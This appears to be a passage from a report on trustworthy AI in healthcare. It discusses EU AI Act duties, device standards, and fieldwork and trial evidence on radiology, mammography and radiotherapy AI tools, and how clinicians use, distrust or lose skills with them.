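Before a workshop on trustworthy AI in healthcare, Bürger, Besouw and colleagues asked the 29 participants to vote on the field's biggest challenge (*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, 2026). Putting the principles of trustworthy AI into practice came first, and getting different groups to agree on the requirements came second. All the participants were researchers, so patients or ward staff might have ranked the challenges differently.

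### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and turns several of these goals into duties for high-risk systems. Under current device law, high-risk systems include most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, because an independent body has to assess it before sale. Four articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that people can trace problems and monitor its use.
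- Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The manufacturer must supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it.
- Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

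These duties leave a lot unspecified. Article 13 puts the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but a radiologist who doubts a prompt is unlikely to stop and open a manual. It also requires performance figures for particular groups of people where appropriate, but it doesn't mention regions of an image, which the British radiologists relied on. Article 14 mentions over-reliance without describing the forms it takes. A manufacturer could warn readers not to trust prompts too much but overlook the reassurance they take from an image with no prompts.

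The six-month minimum is too short for breast screening, where a wrongly dismissed prompt may not be discovered until the woman's next screening, two or three years later. By then, a hospital that kept entries for only the legal minimum would have deleted the one it needed. The requirement should therefore set a longer period, based on how long outcomes take to appear.

### When the duties start

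*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. For AI in medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028. Hospitals and manufacturers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Training readers to interpret the prompt counts would be a sensible way to do this.

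Products already on the market by August 2028 stay outside the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so a public hospital should ask its lawyers whether it counts as a public authority. A private hospital that buys software in 2027 could use it for years without these duties ever applying, so it should write the requirements it needs into the contract.

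The duties could also change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify device law and move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where the four articles above would no longer apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to an attempt to make the same move through the amending regulation, because it would leave devices with the "high-risk" label but no meaningful obligations. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) supported a single set of rules, arguing that device law is already rigorous and that a second set adds paperwork and delays patients' access to new technology.

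In May 2026, negotiators kept medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk duties. The law firm Gleiss Lutz concluded that devices would not be moved out, but MedTech Europe announced that it would pursue its case through the reform of device law. In September, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reported a warning by the association of German TÜV testing bodies that the reform could still take devices out of the Act. The European Parliament planned to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

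Gleiss Lutz explains that the Commission's proposal would require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing further rules under device law. Murovec, a lawyer in Brussels, points out that those rules would then determine what manufacturers must document about human oversight. A team writing requirements now should link each one to a device standard as well as to an article of the Act, so that the requirement keeps some official support if the article stops applying.

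### Device standards

The international standard IEC 62366-1 covers usability engineering, which means designing a device so that people can use it safely. The manufacturer first writes a use specification, which describes the intended patients, the users, the place of use and how the device works. The manufacturer then identifies mistakes users could make, describes the scenarios in which those mistakes could cause harm, and tests the finished interface on some of those scenarios.

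The standard doesn't prescribe how to find out any of this. A manufacturer could describe the place of use as "a meeting room with a projector" and never learn that most people in the room can't read the screen, as was the case at one of the heart hospitals.

ISO 14971 covers risk management and defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The manufacturer has to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. It must try to make the design itself safe before relying on protective measures, and should use warnings and training last.

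Fieldwork can reveal harms that belong in a risk file, as with the mammography tool that gave surgical scars high scores. A hurried reader who accepts such a score may order an unnecessary biopsy. But the French radiologists constantly overruled these scores, and a reader who routinely dismisses them might also dismiss one that marks a cancer returning at the scar. That harm is more severe, and a manufacturer that looked only at the tool's error rate could miss it. The safest solution is a model that scores scars correctly. Showing the earlier operation beside the mark is weaker because it relies on the reader, and a warning in the manual is weaker still.

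### American and British guidance, and FUTURE-AI

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates tools that mark mammograms. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends much the same analysis of users, settings and mistakes as IEC 62366-1.

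In Great Britain, AI tools come under the general medical device regulations. The NHS in England also has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log, a running list of what could harm patients and how the organisation controls it. The hospital's own log is a good place to record local findings, such as readers sharing one screen in the reading room.

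The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA published joint principles on transparency for machine-learning devices in 2024. The principles cover who needs information, why they need it, what they need, and where, when and how to provide it. They come closest to the questions a fieldworker asks, but the answers still have to come from the particular workplace.

The FUTURE-AI guideline, which Karim Lekadir and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025, gives the most detail on involving users. Its 30 recommendations, agreed by 117 experts from 50 countries, cover fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Developers should define the need for explanations with users and then evaluate the explanations with them. They should also log use and check that the system works at each local site. These recommendations are voluntary and rest mainly on expert agreement,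 so they support a fieldwork requirement but don't prove that it will help patients.

### Four requirements and the clauses they serve

The table lists four requirements from the previous section. A match means that the requirement only helps to meet a clause, because each clause also covers much that no single display or log could satisfy.

| Requirement | Clauses it serves | What fieldwork adds | Evidence an assessor could inspect |
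|---|---|---|---|
| Show the centre's record for prompts in the same image region | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14; IEC 62366-1, user interface specification | For the screening reader, on selecting a prompt, as counts with dates | The display compared with the centre's audit; a reading test that includes cancers near the edge |
| Recalculate a prediction when the team corrects a finding | AI Act, Article 14; IEC 62366-1, hazard-related use scenarios | For the whole MDT, after the pathologist reports, on the shared screen beside the findings | Notes from a rehearsal with a deliberate mistake; a record form showing both results |
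| Mention earlier surgery at the site of a mark | AI Act, Articles 9 (risk management) and 13; ISO 14971, hazard identification and risk control | For the reader, as the mark appears, in words beside it | The risk file entry on scars; test results for women whose cancer returned at a scar |
| Log outputs and decisions, and ask for a reason only when the reader goes against the software | AI Act, Articles 12 and 26; ISO 14971, post-production information; FUTURE-AI, traceability | For the audit lead and for colleagues with a similar case, with one short question at the end of the reading | A sample of entries; the rules on access; the list of people who opened the log |

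Assessors should also be able to see the field extract behind each requirement, with identifying details removed, so that they can judge whether one remark at one hospital is enough to support it. Without the extract, the third column looks like the designer's preference.

### Simulated tests and real use

None of these texts requires an ethnographic study. IEC 62366-1 accepts a simulated test of the finished interface. The FDA's human factors guidance recommends observing and interviewing users early in development, then validating the interface in simulated use with at least 15 people from each user group. It reserves testing in actual use for conditions that a simulation can't reproduce.

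A test with 15 people will reveal common problems but can easily miss rarer ones. If one radiologist in 20 would misread a display, the test has about a 54% chance of including at least one who would. Simulations also test only the scenarios that somebody thought of. If nobody has noticed that readers treat an unmarked image as reassuring, the test probably won't check for this. Fieldwork is therefore useful even to a manufacturer that plans only simulated tests.

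Researchers can also use simulations to test designs that would be risky with real patients. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes a British project in which doctors held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean. The doctors used a prototype that only appeared to be AI, in six versions that ranged from presenting information to recommending a treatment. Other clinicians then read the transcripts and judged the decisions. The project could compare the versions on the same cases, which is rarely possible in fieldwork, but mock consultations leave out the pressure of other patients waiting to be seen.

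Most official requirements for information from real use apply after sale. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to collect it, and the AI Act requires the manufacturer to monitor the system and the hospital to report problems. The Act permits testing in real conditions before sale but does not require it. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union extended this option to medical devices in 2026. DLA Piper's *Digital omnibus and AI Act updates*, written while the change was still a proposal, described the extension as particularly relevant for device makers because it would let them gather evidence before launch. Fieldworkers could observe such a test while the manufacturer still had time to change the design.

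Guidelines for researchers are more demanding. FUTURE-AI recommends evaluating an AI tool's clinical usefulness and safety with the people who will use it. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting the first small studies of decision-support AI in live care, recommends that researchers describe their human factors methods and the users involved.

### Audit and surveillance

A log of how each clinician responded to the software lets an audit lead check whether clinicians and software work well together. It also shows who overruled the software before a missed cancer. Lawton and colleagues report that in the British simulation project, the doctors and the actors playing patients all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. They warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who absorb blame for choices that developers and managers made earlier. The participants' agreement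 is evidence of what people expect, not of how courts decide, but the expectation is enough to change behaviour. A reader who is unsure may go along with the software because overruling a warning looks worse afterwards. The log would then show high agreement, which a manager could mistake for proof that the software is accurate.

The AI Act doesn't require a hospital to log individual behaviour. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who checked a result only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A medical log without clinicians' names can meet the article, although the signature on the report will usually reveal who made the decision. A hospital must tell staff and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. If it used another AI system to evaluate staff from the log, that system would be high-risk too, with duties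 from 2 December 2027. A manager with a spreadsheet could do the same evaluation without triggering those duties, so the hospital needs its own rule on using the log to evaluate staff.

How often someone overrules the software is a poor measure of skill. If a tool misjudges scars, a breast radiologist who mostly sees women after surgery will overrule it far more often than her colleagues do, and she will usually be right.

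A workable compromise is to give the audit lead routine counts by software version and type of case, and to store names separately. The hospital would look up a name only after a complaint or a serious incident, under a written procedure that staff had agreed before logging began. This protects staff less in a centre with three readers, where everyone knows who was working that day. The hospital also can't promise that a court will never demand the log, and it should explain both limits to staff at the start.

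### Approved use and local practice

A manufacturer defines a device's intended purpose, and the device's evidence and approval cover that purpose. Staff then adapt the device to their work. In the British trial, for example, some readers treated prompts as evidence.

Whether the manufacturer must deal with this depends partly on how it classifies the behaviour. IEC 62366-1 excludes abnormal use, meaning deliberate departures from normal use that no reasonable interface design could prevent. ISO 14971, however, includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the manufacturer didn't intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. Field notes showing several experienced readers doing the same thing are strong evidence that the manufacturer should have expected it.

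A small local habit, such as looking at the prompts on a second screen, may need only an entry in the hospital's hazard log. Using the software in place of a reader when it is approved only as an aid needs more than that, because nobody has tested what happens to the cancers it misses. Under the AI Act, a hospital that changes a high-risk system's purpose can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The original manufacturer must then cooperate, including by disclosing the system's known limitations and ways of failing.

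If the local practice seems better than the approved one, the hospital can ask the manufacturer to test it and extend the intended purpose. Until the manufacturer has done so, the hospital should return to the approved use, even if staff find it clumsier. The FDA also lets manufacturers seek advance approval for specified changes, which may differ from site to site.

Fieldworkers will sometimes be the first to see unapproved use among staff who were promised confidentiality. The consent form should explain what the fieldworker will report, to whom, and whether the report will include names.

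## Checking the requirements against systems in use

Staff start adapting a system to their work as soon as they begin using it, and this is also when a hospital learns which of its requirements were right. Testing in stages lets the hospital learn some of this earlier and with less risk to patients.

| Stage | Who sees the output | What to watch for | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with staff | Nobody, as there is none yet | Features that one role wants and another would have to work around | Nobody can name a recent case in which the requirement would have mattered |
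| Prototype | A few staff, on old or invented cases | Where they put it, what they misread, whether they notice planted errors | People have to ask what the output means |
| Silent running | Only the test team | Missing or late results, marks per day, disagreements with staff | Results arrive after staff have decided |
| Observed live use | Everyone who would normally see it | Steps that staff skip, add or reorder, and who has stopped looking | Staff rely on a workaround nobody planned |

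### Reviewing the requirements with staff

People readily agree with a requirement in general, so a review works better on particular cases. The researcher brings last week's case list and asks the pathologist which cases called for the feature and what they would have done with it. If nobody can name a case, the requirement probably describes somebody's idea of the job. Meeting with each role separately also helps junior staff speak freely.

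Researchers had conversations of this kind in two UK histopathology laboratories when the pathologists were just beginning to try an AI tool for prostate biopsies. Some wanted the software to handle the normal biopsies for them. Others wanted an assistant that would find and measure tumours and draft the more formulaic reports. They were already quick at prostate biopsies, and they worried that marks on areas they could see were harmless might lead them to order another stain or ask a colleague. One pathologist would have felt free to ignore such a mark if it meant only that an area deserved attention, but not if it meant that the tool had found cancer. The display should therefore state what a mark means, which a tester can check.

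The pathologists also had the opposite worry, that the software might catch something they had missed and somebody might raise it in their appraisal. This worry is about the log, so a review of the screens alone would not have uncovered it.

The laboratories had recently moved from glass slides to digital images, and the scanner sometimes failed to focus on very small or pale specimens. Pathologists then went back to the glass slides, which the software can't analyze. A review should establish what the software displays in those cases, because a blank result could be mistaken for a negative one.

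Staff can't reliably predict how they will react to a tool, so a review only collects their expectations. For *Some observations on the experience of AI decision support systems*, presented in 2026, Procter, Rouncefield and Tolmie followed histopathologists for two years as they tried AI tools for prostate cancer, and compared the tools with the pathologists' expectations. Their conference summary reports strengths, weaknesses and anomalies in productivity, measurement and reassurance, but it doesn't give the individual findings, so it doesn't show which expectations held. The early mammography software did harm in the area of reassurance, so it is worth asking about at every later stage.

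### A prototype at the radiologist's desk

A prototype should run on the equipment staff use, because many faults occur in its connections to that equipment. The Danish project tested Apollo, software that picks out brain MRI scans with possible urgent findings such as a stroke, in a two-day hospital pilot in January 2022. While preparing for the pilot, the team sent it 11 patients' scans, and an hour later it hadn't finished analysing any of them. Nielsen and colleagues traced the fault to scans uploaded by hand, which arrived without a usable copy of the image sequence most important for detecting strokes. Automatic transfer solved the problem, which no accuracy study would have found.

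The neuroradiologist then asked for a separate screen for Apollo, because opening it in a browser tab would have disturbed the layout used for reading scans. Urgent cases appeared in red, which the neuroradiologist found stressful. The software also sometimes kept flagging cases that someone had already reviewed, so the list was becoming a second queue to manage. A suitable requirement is that a case leaves the list once a radiologist has reviewed it. A tester can check this in a minute.

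In the pilot, the neuroradiologist thought that sorting scans by urgency could help on a busy shift, but not on an ordinary day with one or two brain scans waiting. Results that came slightly too early or too late drew attention at the wrong moment. Processing sometimes took ten minutes in early tests, but by 2023 the developers reported that it took two at most.

The Danish team tested whether Apollo could run in a hospital and how staff would relate to it, but did not test its accuracy. Other prototype tests should include deliberate errors, since people who see only correct outputs don't learn to catch wrong ones. At a training session in 2020, one radiologist asked how anyone could trust the software without seeing what it saw, and said they would still have to go through the scan themselves. If every user does that, Apollo can't shorten the work, though it can change its order.

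The study ended before routine use, so it can't show whether the changes helped. For the next trial, the team planned to switch Apollo on and off in alternate weeks. This allows a comparison with little extra effort, although habits from an "on" week may carry over into the next "off" week.

### Running silently beside normal work

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system processes each day's real cases, but only the test team sees the output. The team can count missing results, check whether the rest arrive before staff make their decisions, and see how many marks the system makes on a normal day. It can also compare results across scanners, which often produce slightly different images.

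One centre usually can't measure accuracy this way, because the diseases are too rare. Suppose that screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women and that the software marks about 80% of them. To estimate that share to within five percentage points, the centre would need this many cancers:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

At five per 1,000, that means screening about 49,000 women. Testing accuracy on stored images with known outcomes is much faster, so the silent run can be used to check timing, volume and connections instead.

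Evaluators need a plan for handling disagreements between the software and clinicians before the run begins. In LungIMPACT, an English trial of AI for chest X-rays, the software and the radiology report disagreed on 30.3% of 93,326 images. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) that experts who reviewed these images found something needing action in 23.9% of them. In some of those cases, the radiologist may have spotted it rather than the software.

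At the same rates, a department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would have about 60 disagreements, around 14 of which would need action. The hospital can't wait until the test ends to review them. A reasonable rule is for a radiologist to review, on the same day, every image where the software flagged something the report didn't mention, and to sample the rest.

Silent running can't show how people will respond, since nobody has anything to respond to. It does protect their first impression of the software.

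### First impressions in Brisbane

First impressions mattered a great deal when a large public hospital in Brisbane introduced a commercial tool that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) held 43 interviews with radiologists, registrars (doctors training in radiology) and radiographers, with 16 before the rollout, nine during it and 18 afterwards. Nine people gave more than one interview.

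Four radiologists had tried the tool in 2021 and reported good experiences, but this evidently didn't prepare the rest of the department. Some staff didn't know it had gone live, and a registrar recalled one meeting announcing it but no training. The tool then added extra sets of images to each scan and marked many things that weren't abnormal, including bowel contents. Some of the technical faults later improved, but much of the distrust remained, so Naicker and colleagues recommend a period in shadow mode. They didn't test this. It would have revealed the extra images and false marks, but not the lack of training.

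The researchers counted 56 barriers to using the tool before rollout, 55 during it and 82 afterwards, but the number of interviews differed between these phases. Per interview, they counted 3.5, 6.1 and 4.6 barriers, which fits a difficult rollout followed by a partial recovery. The number of factors that helped rose from 1.1 to 1.6 and then 1.8 per interview.

By the end, radiologists had worked out their own ways of using the tool. One wrote the report before looking at the tool's marks and seldom changed anything afterward. Another looked for lung nodules unaided, then checked the findings against the tool's. A third held reports back for a few hours in case the tool's results arrived after signing. Several ignored the tool. One consultant compared it to "the registrar with clever ideas, but they're all wrong".

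Writing the report before seeing the AI results keeps the radiologist's judgement independent, so a hospital might want all its radiologists to do it. Holding reports back to wait for AI results delays patients. A simple requirement that the image system show whether the results are complete, still on the way or not coming could prevent this.

The interviews can't show how often any of this happened, or whether the marks people ignored were correct. An observer could supply some of this information by recording, for each scan, when the radiologist opened the AI images and whether the report then changed.

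### What a year of use did to skills

Some effects of a system take longer to appear than a pilot lasts. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed the first 12 months of a commercial AI system for planning radiotherapy at a five-site North American hospital group. The system proposes a radiation dose plan, which specialists review and adjust. The researchers worked with 42 people and held 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked, as well as interviews and workshops.

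The system did well on the usual measures, making planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But a senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." Dosimetrists, who draft the plans, had normally made three or four candidates by hand, and now they often stopped after one or two because the software's version looked good enough.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists admitted that they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the software, they managed it but took longer than they used to. They may need this skill when the software fails or a patient's anatomy is unusual.

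This evidence of lost skill is only suggestive. It comes mostly from what people said about themselves, the exercise was informal, and nobody had timed the dosimetrists before the software arrived. A hospital could get firmer evidence with little effort by having each planner make a few plans unaided before the launch and every few months afterward, and comparing their time and quality. Fieldworkers can also count candidate plans from the first week, which would reveal a change long before anyone felt out of practice.

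Some staff devised their own remedies. One made one plan each week without the software. Another ran a weekly bet on its output, and the colleague with the closest prediction won a coffee. The bet is a good exercise because people have to form an opinion before they see the output.

Ehsan and colleagues also added a display showing who had done what to earlier plans, when and why. Only clinicians could see it, they could hide their names, and the hospital kept it apart from performance data. It resembles the system biography that Procter and colleagues proposed in "Holding AI to Account", but it records colleagues' reasons more than whether the software was right. The clinicians considered it "safe enough", which suggests that a shared record is possible if managers can't read it.

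### Faster reports and the same wait

The English NHS has tested AI for chest X-rays on a far larger scale. In 2023 it began funding the tools for 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied how the trusts bought the tools and prepared them for use in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025).

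The programme expected trusts to start using the tools in December 2023, but only 24 were using them by November 2024, and 43 by June 2025. Members of the panels that chose the tools complained of too much technical paperwork and of bids that took little account of local computer systems. They thought a demonstration on their own systems would have helped, which amounts to asking for the prototype stage. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2026) reports that, because of the delays, the first phase of the evaluation could not cover the tools in use.

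Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), which covers the second phase, describes staff as generally positive about the tools, which they valued as a second pair of eyes. Where the effect could be measured, the software moved about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer to the front of the queue. But the effects differed between trusts, with some following up more patients and others fewer. The tools cost slightly less than the previous arrangement, and the health gains were negligible. Many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the effects, and the programme apparently didn't consider this when choosing whom to fund.

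LungIMPACT provides clearer evidence on one use of the software, moving suspicious X-rays up the queue. All five trusts had the AI throughout, and the researchers randomly chose the days on which it reordered the queue. The typical wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The wait for a CT scan stayed at 53 days, and the wait for a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the reordering and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to a summary of the results from UCLH, the London hospital trust that led the trial, the delays came after the report, in telling the patient, booking the scan, and finding a clinic slot and a place at the team meeting.

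Mapping the decision points would have raised this question early. Fieldwork could have shown where the delay occurred, but only a trial could show that reporting X-rays 13 hours sooner made no difference to it.

The trial also included 53 patients with cancer whose X-rays the software had flagged but whose radiology reports listed nothing abnormal. They typically waited 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the software and the radiologist had both found an abnormality. Speeding up the queue doesn't help these patients. They need somebody to look again when the software and the report disagree, and that person will want to know what in the X-ray triggered the flag.

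In June 2026 the government announced £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI to every trust in England by 2029 (Digital Health, *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS*, 2026). It expects the tools to help more patients start treatment within 62 days of referral (UK government, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*). LungIMPACT's results do not support that expectation if trusts use the software only to reorder the queue.

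### The screening trials

Breast screening provides the best evidence that AI can improve results without explaining its output. The Swedish MASAI trial, in which a risk score decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, found no sign of more missed cancers. Gommers and colleagues also report that screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with standard double reading, a significant difference. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly received a clear result.

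Combining these figures with the rates of interval cancers, which appear after a clear result, shows that the improvement came mainly from screening finding more cancers. In the AI group, the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women were the remaining 19.5% of all cancers, so the total was about 7.9 per 1,000 (1.55 ÷ 0.195), of which screening found 6.4. The same calculation for the other group gives a total of 6.7, of which screening found 5.0.

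Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused symptoms. Early detection may save lives in the first group but leads to needless treatment in the second, and the trial can't yet distinguish the two. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the fall in interval cancers as a 12% reduction, which overstates the evidence because the difference could be due to chance.

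Other programmes used AI differently. The table's entries for ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, come from *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The entries for Denmark and for PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The MASAI row gives interim results for the first 80,033 women, from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review.

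| Study | How the reading changed | Cancers found | Women recalled | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | AI chose one or two readers and marked suspicious areas | 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 | 2.2%, against 2.0% | Women allocated at random |
| ScreenTrustCAD | AI took the place of one of two readers | 4% more | 4% fewer | The same women, read both ways |
| Denmark | Fewer double readings, with AI support | 8.2 per 1,000, against 7.0 | About 20% fewer | Before and after |
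| PRAIM | Radiologists could choose to read with AI | 6.7 per 1,000, against 5.7 | 3.7%, against 3.8% | AI and non-AI readings in the same period |

The results point in the same direction, and the Danish programme cut reading work by a third. MASAI is a stronger comparison than the Danish and German ones because it avoids two problems. Danish readers or equipment could have improved for reasons unrelated to AI between the two periods, and German radiologists may have picked which mammograms to read with AI.

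Each of these programmes also changed how the reading was done. In MASAI, some of the extra cancers detected may have been found because high-scoring mammograms received closer attention, so the trial supports the whole arrangement, including its rule for assigning readers. A hospital that bought the same product and simply showed its marks to two readers would be using it in a way the trial didn't test.

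One fear from the fieldwork was that unmarked mammograms would falsely reassure readers, as they did in the British experiment with early software. If this had happened to many readers in the trial, interval cancers should have risen, but the trial found no rise. The average could still hide harm to a small group of women, and outcome counts can't show what readers were thinking when they missed a cancer.

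### When explanations make wrong advice convincing

Several experiments have found that explanations don't reliably help people catch a system's mistakes, which makes the case for requiring them harder to make. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

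The participants weren't clinicians, but clinicians have done little better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure, including chest X-rays. Unaided, their diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when highlighted areas on the X-ray explained the advice.

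Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. When the advice came with explanations, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, a difference that may be due to chance, even though the explanations highlighted areas unrelated to the illness. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) found that doctors trusted advice on chest X-rays more when the software highlighted an area than when it showed typical images for comparison, even if the advice was wrong.

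These experiments give strong evidence about cause and effect because the researchers controlled who saw what. They give weaker evidence about ordinary practice because the participants had no history with the software, couldn't ask a colleague, and had no patient in front of them. In a reading room, people learn over months which of the software's marks to distrust.

The experiments also tested a narrow sort of explanation, in which the software highlights an area and the reader has to supply the reason. A clinician can nearly always think of one. By contrast, when a radiologist wrote "new" on the British screening form, the second reader could check the note against the earlier mammogram. A useful explanation lets the reader check it against something that doesn't come from the software. This is a better requirement than "the system explains its output", and a hospital can test it by planting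 wrong outputs and counting how many the explanation helps people catch.

### Is good performance enough?

Procter and colleagues argued in "Holding AI to Account" that an AI system must provide accounts that clinicians can use, however accurate it is. The hardest case for this argument is the MASAI breast-screening trial, in which the software gave radiologists a score and marks but no reasons in their own terms. Screening still found more cancers with no more false alarms, so an AI system evidently doesn't have to explain each output to be beneficial.

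Some of their reasons are better supported than others. They are right that performance varies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports an average accuracy of 0.89, meaning that the software has an 89% chance of scoring a mammogram with cancer higher than one without. But a new programme should expect accuracy between 0.73 and 0.96, and neither the year nor the design of the studies explains the spread. At 0.73, the software would give the mammogram without cancer the higher score more than one time in four.

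Anyone who thinks good performance is enough therefore has to show it at their own hospital and keep showing it. That evidence is itself a global account, and the evaluators found that many English trusts couldn't produce it.

Experience in Brisbane, where people lost trust early and seldom regained it, supports the argument that trust needs constant renewal. But explaining individual outputs wouldn't have restored trust in a tool that circled bowel contents. Fewer false marks, training and a quick way to report faults would have done more. Clinicians in the radiotherapy study kept accepting plans while saying they didn't know why the software had suggested them. Use can therefore continue without understanding, which makes it a poor sign of the kind of trust anyone should want.

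Their final reason is that the clinician must still justify the decision, but how much justification is needed depends on the decision. When a mammogram went to one reader because of its MASAI score, nobody had to defend that choice for the individual woman, because the programme was following a rule that the trial justifies. When a radiologist recalled a woman, the grounds were visible in the mammogram. Nobody needed the software to explain its output in either case.

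The requirement for an account is sound when clinicians can't check the grounds for an output themselves, however accurate the system is on average. A survival prediction in a multidisciplinary team meeting is one example, because no one can see a 60% chance of survival on a scan. Someone has to tell the patient and colleagues why the team did or didn't operate, and "the software is usually right" is a weak answer when the patient seems atypical.

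HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes a British study of 50,000 women in which AI settled disagreements between readers about as well as human arbitrators did. That is good enough in terms of outcomes, but readers learn nothing when the software overrules them, whereas a human arbitrator can point out what they missed. Programmes that adopt this arrangement will need another way to help readers learn from their mistakes. A monthly review of overruled cases with known outcomes would be a sensible minimum.

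None of the screening studies compared the same software with and without reasons that a reader could check. Until one does, a hospital can't know how much such reasons would add to a system that already performs well. It can still decide where to require them by asking, for each output, who will have to defend the decision and what evidence they could cite without the software.

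## How far findings carry to other hospitals and newer AI

Most hospitals that want to ask those questions won't have their own field study. They will have one from another hospital, often done before the current equipment and software arrived. Before writing requirements from it, they need to work out which findings depended on the hospital, the equipment or the AI of the time.

### Thirteen radiologists in Denmark and Kenya

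A developer can learn something about other hospitals from a few sites if the sites differ and the researchers look for what changes between them. The group that observed chest X-ray reading at nine Danish and Kenyan sites also ran a design study with this aim. In *It depends*, Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) held 19 sessions with 13 radiologists at seven sites, two in Denmark and five in Kenya. They started with mock-ups, then used a prototype that ran a real AI model on anonymised X-rays. Radiologists chose the next X-ray to report, interpreted it without the AI and then with it, and adjusted the software to suit their work.

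The researchers identified ten ways in which the software's usefulness depended on the clinic, the user, the patient or the medical finding. These dependencies affect four settings that somebody has to adjust for each site.

| Setting | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Type of clinic; radiologist's experience | Putting urgent X-rays first helps someone with 100 waiting, but not someone with five |
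| Which findings it looks for | Type of clinic; experience; patient's situation | A collapsed lung may be urgent in an outpatient, but staff already know about it in a patient they are treating for one |
| How certain it must be before it marks something | Medical definitions; experience; patient's situation; workload | One radiologist would accept more false alarms for a collapsed lung than for scarring |
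| How it explains a mark | What the finding looks like | A heat map suits a collapsed lung, which covers a large area, and a box suits a fracture |

Radiologists in Kenya and Denmark worked in much the same way, possibly because their medical training was similar. But they used some terms differently, including "infiltration" and "consolidation", so a Kenyan radiologist could misread the labels of a model trained in Denmark. The health systems and computer systems differed much more. A senior radiologist at a large Kenyan hospital expected managers of private hospitals to want every small finding flagged, because their patients sue more often, even though this would irritate some radiologists.

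The mix of patients also matters, even with the same software. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software detects 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10% of other X-rays. At a trauma centre where 100 of every 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, it would flag 180, and half of those flags would be correct. At an outpatient clinic where only five in 1,000 do, it would flag about 104, and roughly one in 23 would be correct. A fieldworker would probably see radiologists take the flags seriously at the trauma centre and ignore them at the clinic, and neither observation would apply to the other site.

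The study's findings about types of clinic often rest on one or two people, because four of the five Kenyan sites contributed one radiologist each and one of the six Danish radiologists worked at both Danish sites. The prototype also showed no medical history, and nobody measured whether adjusting the settings improved the readings.

Zając and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the threshold for marking a finding, but their participants found the choice arbitrary because they couldn't see what effect it had. Even an estimate of the number of false alarms didn't help much. Individual thresholds would also make it harder for the hospital to track how often the software is right. It would be safer for the department to choose a threshold using its own stored cases, let radiologists vary it within limits, and log the setting with each output.

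### Borrowing a study or repeating it

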